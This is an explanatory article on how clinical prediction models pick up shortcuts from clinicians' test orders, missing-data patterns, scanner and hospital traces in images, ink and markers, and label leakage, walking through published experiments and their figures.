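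The charge model's accuracy also didn't come entirely from clinicians' judgement. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues found that simple models using only demographic and admission details captured most of the predictive signal. The charges include routine items, which the researchers' definition of clinician-initiated data excludes. The researchers could not tell which individual charges reflected a deliberate decision, though a model can learn that an item on nearly every bill has little predictive value.

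### The heart-attack test

In their other experiment, they trained one model on all admissions and another only on heart-attack patients from 2013 to 2017, then tested both on heart-attack patients from 2018. The specialised model did better, although it had far fewer examples.

They interpret this as a sign that the models depend on doctors' diagnoses. When everyone in the group has had a heart attack, receiving the standard treatment reveals little about any one patient, but departures from it are informative. The general model has to infer what the doctors suspected before it can interpret what they did. For example, an order for blood cultures may mean something different after a heart attack than after a hip operation.

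The result fits that explanation, but it also fits others. A model trained only on measurements might also benefit from specialising, since the same blood pressure can have different implications in different diseases. The researchers also gave the specialised model an advantage by identifying heart attacks from the billing category, which hospitals assign after the stay. They acknowledge that choosing the right specialised model during the stay would be a challenge.

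### Why similar accuracy does not reveal the source

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that models trained on full records may be "looking over clinicians' shoulders", meaning they repeat suspicions the clinicians already have. Similar accuracy from a model that uses only orders is weak evidence for this. Suppose that 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a fast pulse, and that 40 of those 200 die, compared with 16 of the other 800. Doctors order a lactate test for exactly the patients with a fast pulse. A model that uses only the pulse and a model that uses only the order will then make identical predictions, with an AUROC of 0.77. A third model given both columns will also score 0.77, whichever one it uses.

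If the hospital starts testing everyone, the pulse model still scores 0.77, but the order model gives every patient the same risk and falls to 0.5. The third model could score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.77.

The extra accuracy of a full-record model is hard to interpret for the same reason. Rajkomar and colleagues' models had access to doctors' notes, which also record what clinicians thought. Their advantage over the charge model might come from measurements or from more detailed information about the clinicians. A better experiment would train separate models on orders, results, and both, using the same patients and hours, and then alter the orders to see how the predictions change.

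Even that experiment could not fully divide the credit between a test's result and the decision to order it. Shahin and colleagues prove that this is impossible from a single dataset if the decision to test may depend on what the test would have shown. The division requires knowing how the results relate to the outcome in all patients, including those who had no test. In a small example, they construct two possible populations that would produce exactly the same records. In one, the true level and the order together provide 0.247 bits of information about a yes-or-no outcome, and in the other they provide 0.556. (One bit would be enough to settle the outcome completely.)

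Using the recorded column, with −1 for untested patients, doesn't solve the problem, because that column also shows whether the test was ordered. Shahin and colleagues show that standard methods for dividing information between two sources will always attribute no unique information to the order, even if the measured values are useless and all the information comes from the doctors' suspicion. Agniel and colleagues' comparison of timing with results avoids this problem because it includes only patients who had the test. For the same reason, it measures only the value of knowing when doctors ordered a test, not whether they ordered it.

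### What an order says about the patient

Clinicians order tests partly in response to the patient's condition, so the orders carry information about the patient. In *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied 13,115 visits by adults to US emergency departments, in which 59% of patients had at least one common laboratory test. Of the patients with tests, 12.8% had low blood oxygen, compared with 5.6% of the others, and 11.7% were breathing fast, compared with 3.9%. A model that used vital signs, medical history, circumstances of the visit and the patient's stated complaint predicted with an AUROC of 0.83 whether doctors would order a test.

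An order therefore partly summarizes facts already in the chart. The part the model could not predict may reflect unrecorded signs of illness, or the habits of the doctor or department. Uninsured patients made up 9% of those who had no tests and 5.9% of those who had tests, a difference that could reflect their age and complaints, their access to care, or both. A model can use all of this information to predict, but only some of it concerns the patient's illness.

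### Missingness indicators

Many models receive information about orders through *missingness indicators*, extra columns that record whether each measurement is absent. Suppose a model fills in missing lactate results with a typical value of 1.0, adds 0.5 points of risk for each unit above 1.0, and subtracts 0.8 points if the indicator shows no test. A patient with a lactate of 4.2 gets 1.6 points, a tested patient with a lactate of 1.0 gets 0, and an untested patient gets −0.8. The tested patient with a normal result counts as sicker than the untested one, much like the patients with normal blood counts at 4 a.m.

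Recent studies mostly find that the indicators improve accuracy, though by very different amounts. *Preserving Informative Presence* (2025) started with a hospital early-warning model based on five vital signs and age. Adding one column for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) cites a more extreme test in intensive care, in which the indicators alone predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.68.

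The gains were larger in *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis* (2026), where indicators raised the AUROC from 0.754 to 0.841 for one type of model and from 0.797 to 0.822 for another. One useful indicator was whether a patient had a result for AFP, a marker doctors use to look for liver cancer. Cirrhosis raises the risk of that cancer, so a doctor who ordered the test may have already suspected or known the diagnosis the model was supposed to make.

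Adding indicators that mark which measurements are missing doesn't always improve predictions. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) compared several methods on 678 patients, 147 of whom had severe trauma. Fitting a separate model for each combination of available measurements worked best overall, which suggests that the pattern of missing measurements was informative. But when the researchers filled the gaps with *multiple imputation*, which draws several plausible values for each missing one, adding indicators worsened predictions for almost every combination. Only 254 patients had any missing measurements, so there was little data from which to learn how each gap related to the outcome.

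Some researchers conclude that models should preserve the natural pattern of testing. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* (2025) argues that doing so may improve accuracy more than collecting exhaustive data would. This is reasonable if the model will be used among the same clinicians with the same habits. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections, also found that indicators of missing values generally performed better than filling those values in, but it warns that indicators require a stable pattern of missingness. For example, if a hospital began to judge nurses on whether they ticked a box for each routine check, the ticks would no longer show which patients the nurses were worried about.

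### When ordering habits change

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term *clinical presence shift* for a change in who gets measured and when, while the patients and their diseases stay the same. Such a change makes a previously reliable sign of illness unreliable. Testing a model only on randomly chosen patients from the same period would miss this problem, but it is still common. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026) reviewed ten studies and found that none had trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones.

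In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tested how models perform when the hospital or the amount of measurement changes. He trained three models on 7,762 intensive-care patients from one institution to predict death in the hospital from the first 48 hours of data. The simplest relied mainly on the latest measurements, the second added trends and variability, and the third also used when and how often measurements were taken. Pike then tested all three on 21,682 later patients at the same institution and on 43,878 patients at 204 hospitals in another database.

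| Information given to the model | AUROC, same institution | AUROC, 204 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends improved predictions both at the original institution and elsewhere. Timing and frequency helped at the original institution but gave no clear benefit elsewhere, and they made predictions slightly worse when Pike gave every hospital equal weight.

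The general decline from the left column to the right is weak evidence about measurement habits, because the patients differed too. Shahin and colleagues show how much such differences can matter with two hypothetical hospitals that use the same imperfect warning flag for sepsis. Patients with the same true condition are equally likely to die at either hospital, but 30% of patients at the first have sepsis, against 70% at the second. Among patients with the flag, 67.6% die at the first hospital and 77.3% at the second, because more of the first hospital's flags are false alarms. A perfect flag and a real difference in care could produce exactly the same data. Pike's comparison of models tested on the same patients is more useful. In that comparison, trends remained useful for prediction but timing did not.

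Pike also trained models on patients from the many hospitals. The timing and frequency of measurements then improved predictions at hospitals outside the training data, including the original institution, even with the training set cut to 7,762 patients. Adding later patients from the original institution to its own training data had not produced a clear benefit elsewhere. This suggests variety in the training data matters more than quantity. A model trained on many measurement habits may learn which signs of concern they share. However, the two databases also differed in their patients and in how they defined variables, and Pike says his study cannot separate those differences from the effect of variety.

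To imitate a change of habits more directly, he deleted measurements at random from the multi-hospital records. With half of them left, the model that used timing and frequency no longer had a clear advantage over the one that used only measurements and trends. With a quarter left, it did worse. Retraining on equally sparse records restored its advantage, so timing was still informative, but the original model had learned to interpret it under other conditions. The retrained model did worse on complete records, so a hospital would need to know which conditions it was in to choose between the two versions.

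Random deletion only roughly imitates a new policy. Doctors who order fewer tests would probably keep the ones for their sickest patients, and the orders might then become more informative. The deletions also removed information about both the patients' bodies and the timing of their tests.

### Using the process deliberately

Agniel and colleagues want researchers to model the recordkeeping process explicitly because they treat its traces as a signal. For example, an insurance database may show that a patient had a test but not the result, and a quick repeat of certain tests suggests that the earlier result was abnormal. They also warn that in studies of treatments, comparing only patients with similar testing could hide harm, because more frequent testing may be an early sign that a patient is responding badly. They accept that a model built on the habits of two hospitals might work only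 there and would need updates as those habits changed.

Whether a prediction based on clinicians' actions is useful depends on who receives it. Shahin and colleagues mention CONCERN, an early-warning system that predicts deterioration from patterns in how nurses document their checks. Researchers have evaluated it in a randomised trial at several sites. Such a system can alert a doctor who has not seen the patient that a nurse is worried. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think predictions from charges could help administrators plan beds and staff.

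The same prediction may be useless or confusing to the doctor whose actions produced it. Suppose she suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. She rules the condition out, but the model's risk score is still high because of her order. If she responds with more tests, those orders could raise the score again. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (2025) describes another possible feedback loop, in which clinicians change their decisions about taking a measurement because they know it affects the score.

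Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore propose that a model meant to guide individual decisions should predict better than one trained only on clinicians' actions. They add that researchers should show that the improvement comes from measurements or other data that clinicians did not initiate, since a higher score alone would not establish this. This requirement would be a useful check on systems such as the Epic sepsis model, whose alerts are of little help if the doctor already suspects sepsis.

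They also suggest running the two kinds of model side by side. After a scan for a blood clot in the lungs, a model trained on clinicians' actions might rate a patient low-risk because the doctors have stopped treating the case as urgent, while a model trained on the images rates the same patient high-risk. Either the image model has misread the scan or the doctors have missed something, so someone should review the case.

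## Medical images: matched tests, new hospitals and planted marks

Hospital charts store a test order and its result in separate columns, so a researcher can give a model one without the other. An X-ray isn't divided this way, because the pixels that show a patient's lungs also carry traces of the scanner, the ward and the technician, who places a small metal marker in the picture to distinguish left from right. Some traces reveal what a clinician already thought. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists ink circles around suspicious moles, rulers laid beside them, and the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It also lists blur in brain scans, which looks like a flaw in the image but can come from the tremor of Parkinson's disease.

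Neural networks detect these traces very well. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify which of three US hospital systems had produced a chest X-ray. It was right for 99.95% of images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai in New York. The metal markers helped, but the network could identify the hospital system without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the system with at least 95% certainty.

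Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without an error in 6,254 images. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a US hospital group, showed that models can use such traces to predict even which foods and drinks patients avoid. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a study of osteoarthritis. Medical Independent (2025) reports that the networks predicted which patients avoided refried beans with an AUROC of 0.63, and which avoided beer with an AUROC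 of 0.73.

A knee X-ray can reveal facts related to what a patient drinks, even though it doesn't show the drinking itself. In a companion study, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre took an X-ray, and found that patients differed considerably between centres. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that a network could also learn the year of the X-ray. Part of the signal may also come from the body, since a knee gives some indication of sex, age and weight, which are probably related to beer drinking. An AUROC well above 0.5 therefore doesn't establish that the image shows the thing predicted.

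These experiments show that a model can detect the traces, but not that a model trained to find a disease relies on them. To test whether it does, researchers have matched the patients in the test set, tried models at new hospitals, and altered the marks in the images.

### Matching the patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained separate models to predict fracture and 19 other facts from the images. The AUROC was 1.00 for predicting the model of the scanner, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. Another model, given only facts about the hospital's process, such as the department, the scanner and the wait, predicted fracture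 with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve the AUROC.

To find out what the image model relied on, the researchers kept the model the same and changed the test set. They kept all 207 X-rays with fractures and paired each with a fracture-free X-ray from a patient as similar as possible in chosen respects.

To see why this works, suppose that 80% of fracture images come from the emergency scanner, but only 20% of images without fractures do. A model that detects only the scanner correctly ranks 64% of pairs containing one image of each kind and ties another 32%, so its AUROC is 0.80. If 80% of the images without fractures also come from the emergency scanner, its AUROC falls to 0.50, while a model that detects the fracture itself keeps its score.

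| How the researchers chose the images without fractures | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department, priority and other process variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Badgeley and colleagues concluded that it had been predicting fractures from information about the patient and the healthcare process, without detecting the fractures themselves.

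The influences of the patient and the recordkeeping process overlap, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.67 can't be attributed entirely to the patient, or the fall from 0.67 to 0.52 entirely to the recordkeeping process. A model that infers low body weight from an image has learned something true about the patient. But matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates of the two most-used scanners, probably because patients with different symptoms go to different departments.

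The model was also weak. The researchers needed to train many models quickly, so they shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels and passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs. They then compressed the network's 2,048 outputs into the ten combinations that varied most between images. The scanner's model was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A hairline fracture alters few pixels, and much of the evidence for it may have disappeared before the data reached the final model. The experiment shows that traces of the patient and the process can produce an AUROC of 0.78 on their own. It is weaker evidence that a model given finer detail would not use the fracture.

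### Why another fracture model passed

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model that William Gale and colleagues had built at the University of Adelaide. Its AUROC was 0.99 on a random test set and 0.99 on a fully matched one. The two projects differed in many ways at once:

- Gale's team had about twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed fractures, compared with 3% at Mount Sinai.
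- They partly checked their labels by hand. At Mount Sinai, software inferred fractures from radiologists' notes, and a fracture anywhere in the image counted.
- One network first located the hip joint and cropped the image around it. A second then examined the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, nearly twelve times as many as the Mount Sinai model received.
- All the Adelaide patients came from an emergency department, while Mount Sinai's also included inpatients and outpatients. Process variables were more strongly associated with fracture at Mount Sinai.

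Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. The cropping and resolution seem especially likely to matter, because the cropping removed the edges of the image, where many traces of the recordkeeping process lie, and the resolution preserved the detail of the bone. The narrower range of patients also made recognising a department less useful to the model.

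The Adelaide data contained fewer variables to match on, so the test was easier to pass. The main weakness of matching is that it can only balance what someone recorded. If technicians positioned patients differently when they suspected a fracture, and nobody wrote that down, a model could use the difference and still pass. But an unrecorded difference would have to track fractures very closely to produce a score of 0.99 among patients from one kind of department.

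Matching can also be too strict for some purposes. Frail people break hips more often, so a model that detects frailty is using a real risk factor. As with predictions from clinicians' actions, whether that helps depends on who reads the score. Suppose a patient's age doubles her odds of a fracture, and the model already accounts for her age, which it detects from the X-ray. A doctor who doubles the odds again because of her age has counted it twice.

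Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that combined the image model's score with facts about the patient as if the two were independent. The formula's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the patient facts alone and 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The image score helped, but some of its information overlapped with the patient facts.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

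A more common test, which Pike used in intensive care, is to try a model on data from hospitals that contributed nothing to its training. Zech and colleagues did this for pneumonia with 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the NIH and Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

| Training data | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC at both combined | AUROC at Indiana |
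|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined test set, far higher than on either hospital's images separately. AUROC measures how often a model ranks an image with pneumonia above one without it. In the combined set, roughly nine out of ten pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and eight out of ten of the others came from NIH, so a model could rank most such pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

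The difference in pneumonia rates came partly from recordkeeping. Most of Mount Sinai's images were taken on portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so its patients probably did have more pneumonia. But the software that labelled its images also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The recorded rates are therefore ambiguous in the same way as the two districts' rates.

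Transfer results are hard to interpret because patients, labels and equipment all change together. The model trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH, but not all of that drop can be attributed to reliance on Mount Sinai's practices. The model trained at NIH scored only 0.750 at NIH, so the cases there were harder, or the labels less accurate, for both models. Comparing each model with the locally trained one is more informative. The Mount Sinai model trailed by 0.033 on NIH's images, and the NIH model trailed by 0.107 on Mount Sinai's. These gaps are still rough measures, since part of a locally trained model's score may come from local shortcuts.

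Zech and colleagues then isolated the recordkeeping process much better. They built five collections of images, each from 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
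| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the models did at the two training hospitals, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the models performed about as well at Indiana as at the training hospitals. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital's identity when it helped predict the label. It is less certain that the imbalance made them worse at Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

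Training on both hospitals also helped. In the original data, the combined model had the highest score at Indiana, 0.815, although it could easily have relied on the difference in rates. Its lead is uncertain for the same reason, but it fits Pike's finding that variety in the training data helps a model perform elsewhere.

### COVID-19 and the borrowed negatives

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of the training sets took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

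The researchers rebuilt a typical training set from 408 images, mostly of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 older NIH images. They built a second set that looked safer because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the final version of the study, reports that a network trained on the first set scored 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. A network trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on new images from its own sources and 0.70 on the first set. The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost more than half.

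The researchers tested other explanations for the fall. Simpler models showed the same gap, as did nine other network designs, including three that other teams had built specifically for COVID-19. The researchers also considered that images from scientific papers might show unusually obvious disease. The gap remained when they relabelled the Spanish images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

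Taking positive and negative images from the same hospitals over the same period reduced the problem. A network trained on a third set, collected this way, scored 0.80 on the outside images, compared with 0.70 for one trained on the earlier Spanish set, which had about twenty times as many images. Cropping every image to its central 75% cut off the text markers, but the networks did no better at new hospitals. DeGrave thinks they probably switched to other clues, such as the size of the lungs in the frame or the texture of the image.

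### Shortcuts that travel

A model can also pass a test at a new hospital by using shortcuts that still work there. In both of the original COVID-19 datasets, men were more likely than women to be positive, and patients' shoulders were higher in the positive images. Networks could also detect a patient's sex accurately at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues therefore judged that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19 in the lungs, though they could not measure that share directly.

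Chest tubes are a more serious example, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat a collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to recognise the tube and then do well at every hospital whose test images include treated patients. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without tubes, it could miss a collapsed lung when a doctor needed help finding it. Testing at more hospitals would not expose the problem if they all supplied the same mixture of treated and untreated cases.

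Average scores can also hide failures. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi explains in MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. A hospital that checks only the overall AUROC could therefore choose the wrong model for a large group of its patients.

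### Changing the mark and keeping the patient

The most direct test changes the suspected clue but not the patient's condition. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery, so the ink shows that a doctor was suspicious. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without ink, then drew on the skin and photographed them again. They gave both sets, along with versions cropped to remove the ink, to a network that regulators had approved for the European market.

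| Images | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles cleared | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 90 of 107 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 49 of 107 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 104 of 107 | 3 | 0.993 |

The moles were the same, so the 41 extra false alarms almost certainly came from the ink. The AUROC fell much less because it measures only ranking. If the ink had raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not have changed, however many harmless moles crossed the threshold for a warning.

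Cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than the original photographs without ink. This suggests that other things around the mole had also misled the network, or that it works better when the mole fills the frame. The ink probably had its effect because dermatologists had marked more of the melanomas than of the harmless moles in the training images, but the experiment didn't test that.

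Scale bars can impair classification even more. In a later experiment, Winkler, Sies and Fink superimposed different bars on images of skin lesions. With four of the bars, the network correctly identified between 0% and 43.9% of harmless lesions. One bar reduced the AUROC from 0.953 to 0.520, which is close to chance.

DeGrave and colleagues made similar changes to X-rays. They first used *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the text markers and the edges of the image. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative patient. It fell only from 99.995% to 98.7% for the positive patient, so other features still supported that prediction. Swapping 1,000 random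 patches of the same size usually had much smaller effects, so the editing itself probably didn't cause the change. Repeating the experiment on a random sample of images confirmed that the markers affected predictions more generally.

These experiments establish cause and effect better than matching or transfer can, but only for clues that someone thought to test. It is easy to draw on skin or move a marker, but much harder to change the faint texture a scanner leaves across a whole image without also altering the signs of disease. The size of the effect also doesn't show how much of a model's ordinary accuracy depends on the clue. Ink that appeared in only 1% of a clinic's images could ruin the predictions for those images but barely affect the clinic's average accuracy.

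Researchers can search more broadly for shortcuts by hiding parts of the image. *Mask of truth* (2024) masked different regions and measured how well networks still performed. It found strong evidence that networks used regions of chest X-rays that were irrelevant to the disease. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the AUROC showed no sign of a shortcut, although the paper warns that shortcuts can be better hidden there. DeGrave also describes an earlier study in which COVID-19 networks remained accurate when given only the borders of the X-rays, without the lungs. The borders therefore contain enough information to predict the label, though a network given the whole image might also use the lungs.

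### Foundation models and the scanner

Most of these experiments used networks trained for one task. Many newer systems start from a *foundation model*, a large network that learns general features from huge numbers of images, usually without diagnoses. Developers then adapt it to particular tasks. The theory of simplicity discussed earlier suggests that more data can also help a model recognise where each image came from, so this broad training may not make models less sensitive to local habits.

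Evidence so far shows that foundation models still have the problem. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, describes research where many pathology models, which analyse microscope images of tissue, represented the medical centre more strongly than the biology. Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem. On tests of robustness to different stains and scanners, a small model trained to imitate a larger one outperformed bigger models.

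Pathology allows an unusually clean experiment because a laboratory can scan the same slide on several scanners. The tissue is identical each time, so any change in a model's output comes from the recordkeeping process. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five leading models this way. In a plot of the models' representations of the slides, the points for four models grouped by scanner, not by specimen. The fifth, UNI, looked unaffected in the plot, but numerical measures showed that it too gave different results on different scanners.

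The same matched images can help correct the problem. The researchers trained an additional layer with a *contrastive* penalty, which encourages a network to give similar representations to images that belong together, in this case images of the same tissue from different scanners. Predictions became more consistent across scanners for every model. They also became more accurate on a test task involving EGFR, a gene that affects the choice of lung cancer treatment, so the scanner's traces were not necessary for good performance. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reported similar benefits from adjusting foundation models after their initial training, and recommended matched images of this kind as a practical resource.

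*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) attributes the failures of brain MRI foundation models on new datasets to the models representing image content differently in each dataset. Removing the part of a representation that identifies the hospital would not fix this, because the representation of the brain itself varies between datasets.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that researchers can identify the scanning site from a brain MRI network's internal features even before the network's main training. Scanners differ so much that the differences carry through an untrained network. Finding the site in a trained model's features is therefore not enough to show that training put it there, and researchers need to compare those features with the untrained network's.

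### Has the problem shrunk?

Researchers now have better ways to detect shortcuts and, for scanners and stains, a remedy that works in experiments. But site and scanner still strongly affect models from 2025 and 2026. Studies have used such different images and measures that nobody can say how much the problem has changed since 2018.

Methods for removing shortcuts also have limits that larger models won't overcome. One common approach trains a network until nobody can tell from its features which source an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues explain that this cannot work on the early COVID-19 datasets because the source and the disease are the same variable, so removing information about one also removes information about the other. The only solution is to collect different data, as the researchers did for their third dataset.

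Corrections may not work at other hospitals either. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes attempts to make X-ray models equally accurate for different groups of patients. The corrections worked best on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, and the gaps between groups reappeared elsewhere. Hill's team reached a similar view from their knee X-rays. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes them calling it critical to recognise "how difficult it is to remove these effects".

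The matched slides only help with differences that come from the scanner. Two scans of the same slide train a network to ignore the scanner because everything else stays the same. But two X-rays of a patient with a chest tube would both show the tube, even if they were taken on different machines. To stop a model from relying on the tube, developers would need images of collapsed lungs from before treatment, and would have to know when each image was taken relative to the diagnosis.

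## Label leakage: what the model knew and when it was recorded

Many entries in a hospital chart, like the chest tube in an X-ray, exist only because someone had already noticed the problem. But most of these entries are timestamped, so researchers can check which of them were available when a model made a prediction.

### One admission as a timeline

The man recovering from a hip operation had a urinary infection that spread to his blood on a Monday. Suppose a model must predict whether he will have a sepsis code at the end of his stay. The table shows which entries the model could legitimately use at two prediction times, one before the doctor ordered tests and one after.

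| Entry | When it entered the chart | Available at 22:30 on Monday? | Available at midnight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and pulse | Monday, 22:00 | Yes | Yes |
| Orders for blood tests and cultures | Monday, 22:40 | No | Yes, but they reveal the doctor's suspicion |
| White cell count | Monday, 23:30 | No | Yes |
| First dose of antibiotics | Monday, 23:45 | No | Yes, but it reveals the doctor's suspicion |
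| Note of "probable sepsis" | Tuesday morning | No | No |
| Bacteria in Monday's blood | Wednesday | No | No, even if the result carries Monday's date |
| Length of stay | Saturday | No | No |
| Sepsis code | After discharge | No | No, because it is the label |

A researcher who downloads the chart a year later sees all eight rows. A model given every row except the code will predict the code almost perfectly, but nobody could use that model on a Monday night, because some of those rows would not have been recorded yet.

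### Three kinds of leakage

The simplest kind of leakage comes from inputs that staff recorded after the prediction time, and often after the outcome. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV, a public database of admissions to a Boston hospital. Their predictions from a model's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.975 using records from the whole stay and 0.914 using only the first 48 hours. The later records include orders for comfort care, which doctors write when they expect a patient to die. They also include signs that patients were getting sicker, so leakage doesn't account for the whole difference.

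The extra data also changed which method looked better. With data from the whole stay, an alternative that broke the activations into simpler features scored 0.997, higher than the original activations. It scored only 0.836 with 48 hours of data, well below them.

Label leakage is easy to miss. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) report that their earlier model, meant to predict deaths using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care, had received each patient's total length of stay. They also excluded MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes, which have no timestamp and are typically assigned by coders at discharge. A code for kidney failure might describe the patient's condition on arrival or a complication two weeks later.

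Another kind of leakage comes from inputs that define the outcome. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. If researchers label patients by their creatinine and give the model the same measurement, it only has to learn the rule they used. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and found an average accuracy of 95.5% in those with high leakage and 80.2% in those with none.

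That gap is only a rough guide, because the studies had different patients and tasks. When the reviewers added the defining measurements to otherwise identical models, accuracy rose by 1 to 8 percentage points, although the models were already accurate enough to have little room to improve. The reviewers also counted creatinine as leakage in some studies that measured it before the outcome, but an early creatinine result is a legitimate input if the task is to predict who will develop the disease later.

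Inputs that encode a clinician's suspicion are harder to classify. The 22:40 order for blood cultures is available at midnight, and it doesn't settle whether the man has sepsis. It is a legitimate input for forecasting the code, but it counts as leakage in a system meant to warn the doctor who placed the order.

### Live data and later extracts

A timestamp doesn't always show when an entry became available. Suppose the nurse measures the man's temperature at 22:00 but doesn't type it in until 23:15, entering 22:00 as the time. A later extract will show a fever at 22:00, but a model running at 22:30 would not have had that reading.

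In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured the effect of such differences at the University of Michigan's hospital. Each day, their model estimated every inpatient's risk of infection with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that patients often catch in hospital. They had developed it with a research database, which received entries between a day and a week after staff made them. To run it on current patients, they built a live feed with a delay of less than eight hours. A year later, they extracted the same patients' data from the research database and ran the model again.

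| Source of the data | Period | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Research database | July 2019 to June 2020 | 0.778 |
| Research database | July 2020 to June 2021 | 0.783 |
| Live feed | July 2020 to June 2021 | 0.767 |

With the research data, the model did slightly better on the new year's patients than on the earlier ones, as the middle row shows. Using the live feed instead lowered its score by 0.016, so the overall fall from 0.778 to 0.767 came from the change of data rather than from a new year with different patients in the middle of a pandemic. The 0.016 difference is small and not statistically significant. The model's estimated probabilities also became less accurate, mostly because of the change of year.

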